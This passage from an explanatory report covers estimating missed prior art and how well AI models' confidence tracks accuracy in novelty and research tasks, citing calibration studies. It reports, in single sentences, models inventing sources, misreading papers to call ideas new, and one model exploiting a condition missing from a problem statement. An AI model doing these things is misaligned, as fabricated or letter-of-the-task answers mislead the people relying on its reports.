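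Another method compares two searches for the same idea and needs no known precedents. Suppose search A finds 20 relevant documents and search B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15, or two-thirds. If A also found two-thirds of all the relevant documents, the total is about

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Between them the searches found 25 different documents, so about five remain that neither found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next. The estimate doesn't show whether any of those five contains the whole idea.

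The estimate also assumes that a document A misses is no harder than any other for B to find. Similar searches break this assumption because they miss many of the same documents. Suppose 60 relevant documents exist, and 30 of them use terms that neither search tried. The two lists could be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 30 documents with five missed, when the searches had actually missed 35.

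PatEx-Bench shows that two search methods can be far from independent. Wang and colleagues' small agent found 25.1% of the examiners' documents with only exact keywords, and 37.2% with only embeddings. If the two searches were independent, together they would find about 53%. The agent found 38.7% when it had both methods and a ranked keyword search. The shortfall may be partly because the methods shared a limit of 50 steps. But the same model also wrote all the queries, and a document with an unhelpful abstract is hard to find by any method.

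Running two copies of one model is therefore a weak form of this test. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that agents may share training histories, so their agreement may reflect shared errors. A patent searcher who works by class and an agent that works by keyword would make a better pair. The estimate of missing documents can also be too high. If one search covers patents and the other covers papers, the lists will barely overlap however thorough both searches are, and the formula will produce a huge estimate.

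### Confidence on other tasks

A quicker approach would be to ask the model how sure it is. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether such answers can be trusted, but they used questions about facts, documents and mathematics, so any conclusion about novelty has to be inferred from their results.

Recent models are fairly well calibrated on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured a Brier score of 0.103 and an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. The one human who took the test scored 0.105 and 0.053. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.251 and 0.169, so calibration has improved along with accuracy.

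Confidence seems less reliable when an agent has to search. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. When the agents said they were 90% to 94% confident, even the best of them was right only 53% of the time. Their confidence was still useful for ranking answers, since accuracy was close to zero when they reported less than 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average when they reported more than 95%.

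Searching may itself cause some of the overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence with and without tools on questions it got wrong both ways. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in the wrong answers was 86% without tools, 91% with web search, and 97% after training to search better. Tools that run code had the opposite effect. On one set of competition problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without tools to 87% after training with code. Running code can show that a calculation is wrong, while a web search returns plausible text whether or not the answer is right. A novelty search has no equivalent check, so it may be prone to the same overconfidence, but Xuan and colleagues didn't test that.

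The same number can also mean different things from different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98%, but they were right 97% and 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time and reported only 89%. In a separate test, agents had to answer questions from a folder of financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents lowered accuracy by between 4 and 18 percentage points, and Sánchez found that confidence did not fully reveal which answers were wrong. (An audit of the automatic grader found that some of the study's conclusions depended on it.)

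Lin and colleagues followed agents through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. *DualStake* (2026) notes that calibration has received relatively little attention for agents that search over many rounds, the kind best suited to looking for prior art.

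Asking a model for a probability at each step and multiplying them can give the wrong answer when the steps are linked. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. The steps of a novelty search are linked, since the unusual wording that hides a document from a search may also make it hard to recognise.

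Models are especially overconfident about research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model gave the remaining 87 an average probability of 62% and settled nine (10%) over the next three weeks. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

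The model's forecasts still helped to rank the problems. It settled four of the 17 it had given at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. The model had chosen only problems it rated as promising, so the study doesn't show how it would rate an ordinary list.

### Better confidence through training and prompts

Xuan and colleagues trained small search agents with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. One version of the reward subtracted a penalty based on the squared error of the agent's confidence, as in the Brier score. The best version also gave any correct answer a higher reward than any wrong one, so an agent couldn't do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68%, and the improvement carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. Training a novelty checker this way would require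 many ideas whose status is known. Hidden precedents could supply some of these.

Clearer instructions can improve calibration without additional training. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave models a guide to what each range of confidence scores means, with 95 to 100 reserved for absolute certainty. The models had to decide whether a text was faithful to its source. Calibration improved for every model tested, and the newest ones lost no accuracy. The task resembles checking whether an earlier document supports a claim about it, so the method might improve calibration there too, though it would not reveal what a model's search had missed.

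A model can also decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, penalises wrong guesses, so a model that abstains when it would otherwise guess wrong can beat one that always answers. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of current results, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest overall, with 54 to Claude Fable 5.1's 46. Tests of novelty checks rarely give credit for abstaining, and one counted the AI Scientist's undecided cases as "not novel".

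### What novelty tests reveal about confidence

Khaitan and colleagues' study includes a small, accidental test of whether a model can tell that a problem has already been solved. They wanted only problems with no solution in the literature, but other mathematicians had already settled six of the 100 when the model made its list. The model recognised one of these and described the other five as open, which means at least 5% of its "open" labels were wrong. It gave probabilities only for solving the problems, so we don't know how confident it was that they were open.

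Researchers have tried only one confidence signal on novelty itself, which is whether a model's repeated answers agree. When Sternlicht and colleagues had models compare pairs of ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 split its six answers evenly on 35% of pairs under some prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on more than half. Even splits were generally more common when one idea was machine-written. An even split is a useful warning that the model can't separate the ideas.

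Unanimous answers are less informative than they look. In at least ten cases, retrieved papers led GPT-5.4 to the same wrong answer all three times it was asked. Repeating a question exposes random variation, but not a misreading that the model makes every time. Since changing one statement in the prompt can reverse more than half of a judge's verdicts, asking in several different ways is a better check than repeating the same question. Even then, a precedent the search missed can't affect any of the answers.

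Novelty scores are a poor substitute for probabilities too. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Three models then rated the hypotheses on the same nine-point scale. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists', on novelty or any other criterion. The models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. When models compared two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when the question was reworded without changing its meaning. A novelty score of 7 out of 9 from these models therefore can't be read as a 78% chance that a hypothesis is new. The three models that gave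 ratings date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Models also sometimes invent or misread sources, which is another reason for doubt. Schopf and colleagues checked the reasons that six models gave for their novelty scores. Between 5% and 14% of the points about what was already known had no support in the material provided, compared with 1% to 3% of the points about what was new. The models were given the related papers, so these figures don't show how often a model invents a reference during an open search, as GPT-5 did when asked about error-correcting codes.

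If a model says an idea has been done and cites an invented source, a reader can catch the error by looking for the source. A misreading that leads a model to call an idea new is harder to notice. If the model finds the right paper, wrongly decides that it describes something else and leaves it out of the answer, the reader sees only a confident claim that the idea is new.

### What a well-supported answer contains

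Readers could check an answer that included the model's interpretation of the idea, where it searched and up to what date, the closest earlier work with the relevant passages, the remaining differences, and a probability with its basis. For the travel case with a handle-operated brake, suppose a search found the cabin bag and the pushchair manual but missed the Japanese camera case.

| Part of the answer | Example |
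|---|---|
| Claim as understood | A travel case with two wheels along one bottom edge, a handle that telescopes into the case, and a brake that locks the wheels whenever the handle is fully in |
| Search | American and European patents and English-language manuals made public before 1 March 2024, with a list of the queries |
| Closest work | A 2009 cabin bag with the wheels (column 2) and handle (column 3); a 2012 pushchair manual with the brake (page 6) |
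| Remaining difference | No document found has all three elements |
| Probability | 83% that no single earlier document discloses the whole claim, assuming even odds beforehand and based on finding 16 of 20 hidden precedents |

This answer is wrong, because the Japanese application discloses every element. But a reader can see from it that nobody searched Japanese documents, and can order that search before spending money on a patent. The reader can also ask whether the 20 hidden precedents were all in English. If they were, the 83% doesn't apply to prior art in other languages. A reader told only that the idea is "83% likely to be new" wouldn't see either problem.

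The starting probability, $q$, should also be stated openly. Ideally it would come from how often similar ideas have turned out to be new. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found confirmed sources for 24% of the machine-written documents they examined, so somebody checking similar documents might start at about 76%, or lower to allow for sources the experts missed. Without such a record, the answer can give results for several starting probabilities. In the example, the search raises a starting probability of 20% to 56%, and one of 80% to 95%. A reader with good reason to think the field is crowded can then use the lower figure.

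Some research systems already produce parts of such an answer. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a system for machine-learning theory that assumes each claim is already known and looks for evidence that it is. It labels the claim open, partly known, known, or known in an equivalent form. If it finds a known result, it has to change the claim or show that the earlier result doesn't cover it. The "equivalent" label is useful because, as with Erdős problem 515, the earlier work may use almost none of the same words as the question.

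*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which used AI on problems about Banach spaces, likewise has separate categories for questions the literature had already answered (140 attempts) and questions whose answers the literature implied (116). It describes its searches as targeted but not exhaustive, and calls the novelty of the remaining results "provisional" until specialists have checked. This description is honest, but it doesn't include a probability, so nobody can later tell whether the searchers were too confident or too cautious.

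### Scoring forecasts when "new" is never final

One objection is that a probability of novelty can't be tested, because no event ever proves that an idea was new. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a precedent for an idea could still turn up fifty years later.

A forecast can still be scored on what people have found so far. AI results on 81 Erdős problems initially had no known precedent. By mid-2026, people had found comparable earlier work for about 30% of them. Nobody recorded probabilities for these results, but suppose one forecaster had given each a 90% chance of being new and another had said 70%. Their Brier scores would now be about 0.25 and 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the more confident forecaster is already behind, and any further precedents would widen the gap.

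A fixed deadline makes the question easier to settle. A forecaster can estimate the chance that somebody will identify an earlier disclosure within two years, as well as judging whether the idea is new. Everyone has to agree in advance on the exact claim and the cut-off date. Khaitan and colleagues' study shows why both matter. Other mathematicians published solutions to three of the conjectures after the forecast date, but that doesn't make the earlier "open" labels wrong. In two other cases, the model exploited a condition missing from the written problem, so it answered the question as stated but not the one mathematicians meant to ask.

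The harder problem is that people don't search equally thoroughly for every precedent. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 ideas an 80% chance of being new, and 20 of them are old. If people find precedents for only ten, 90% will appear new. The forecaster will look too cautious, and a rival who said 90% will look perfectly calibrated. Obscure ideas would be the worst affected, since hardly anybody has a reason to search for their sources.

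Experts could reduce this bias by searching thoroughly for precedents to a random sample of the ideas, with the same effort for each and without seeing the forecasts. They would still miss some precedents, so the true share of old ideas would be at least as high as the share they found. If a forecaster was too confident that ideas were new even by that count, missed precedents could not explain the overconfidence.
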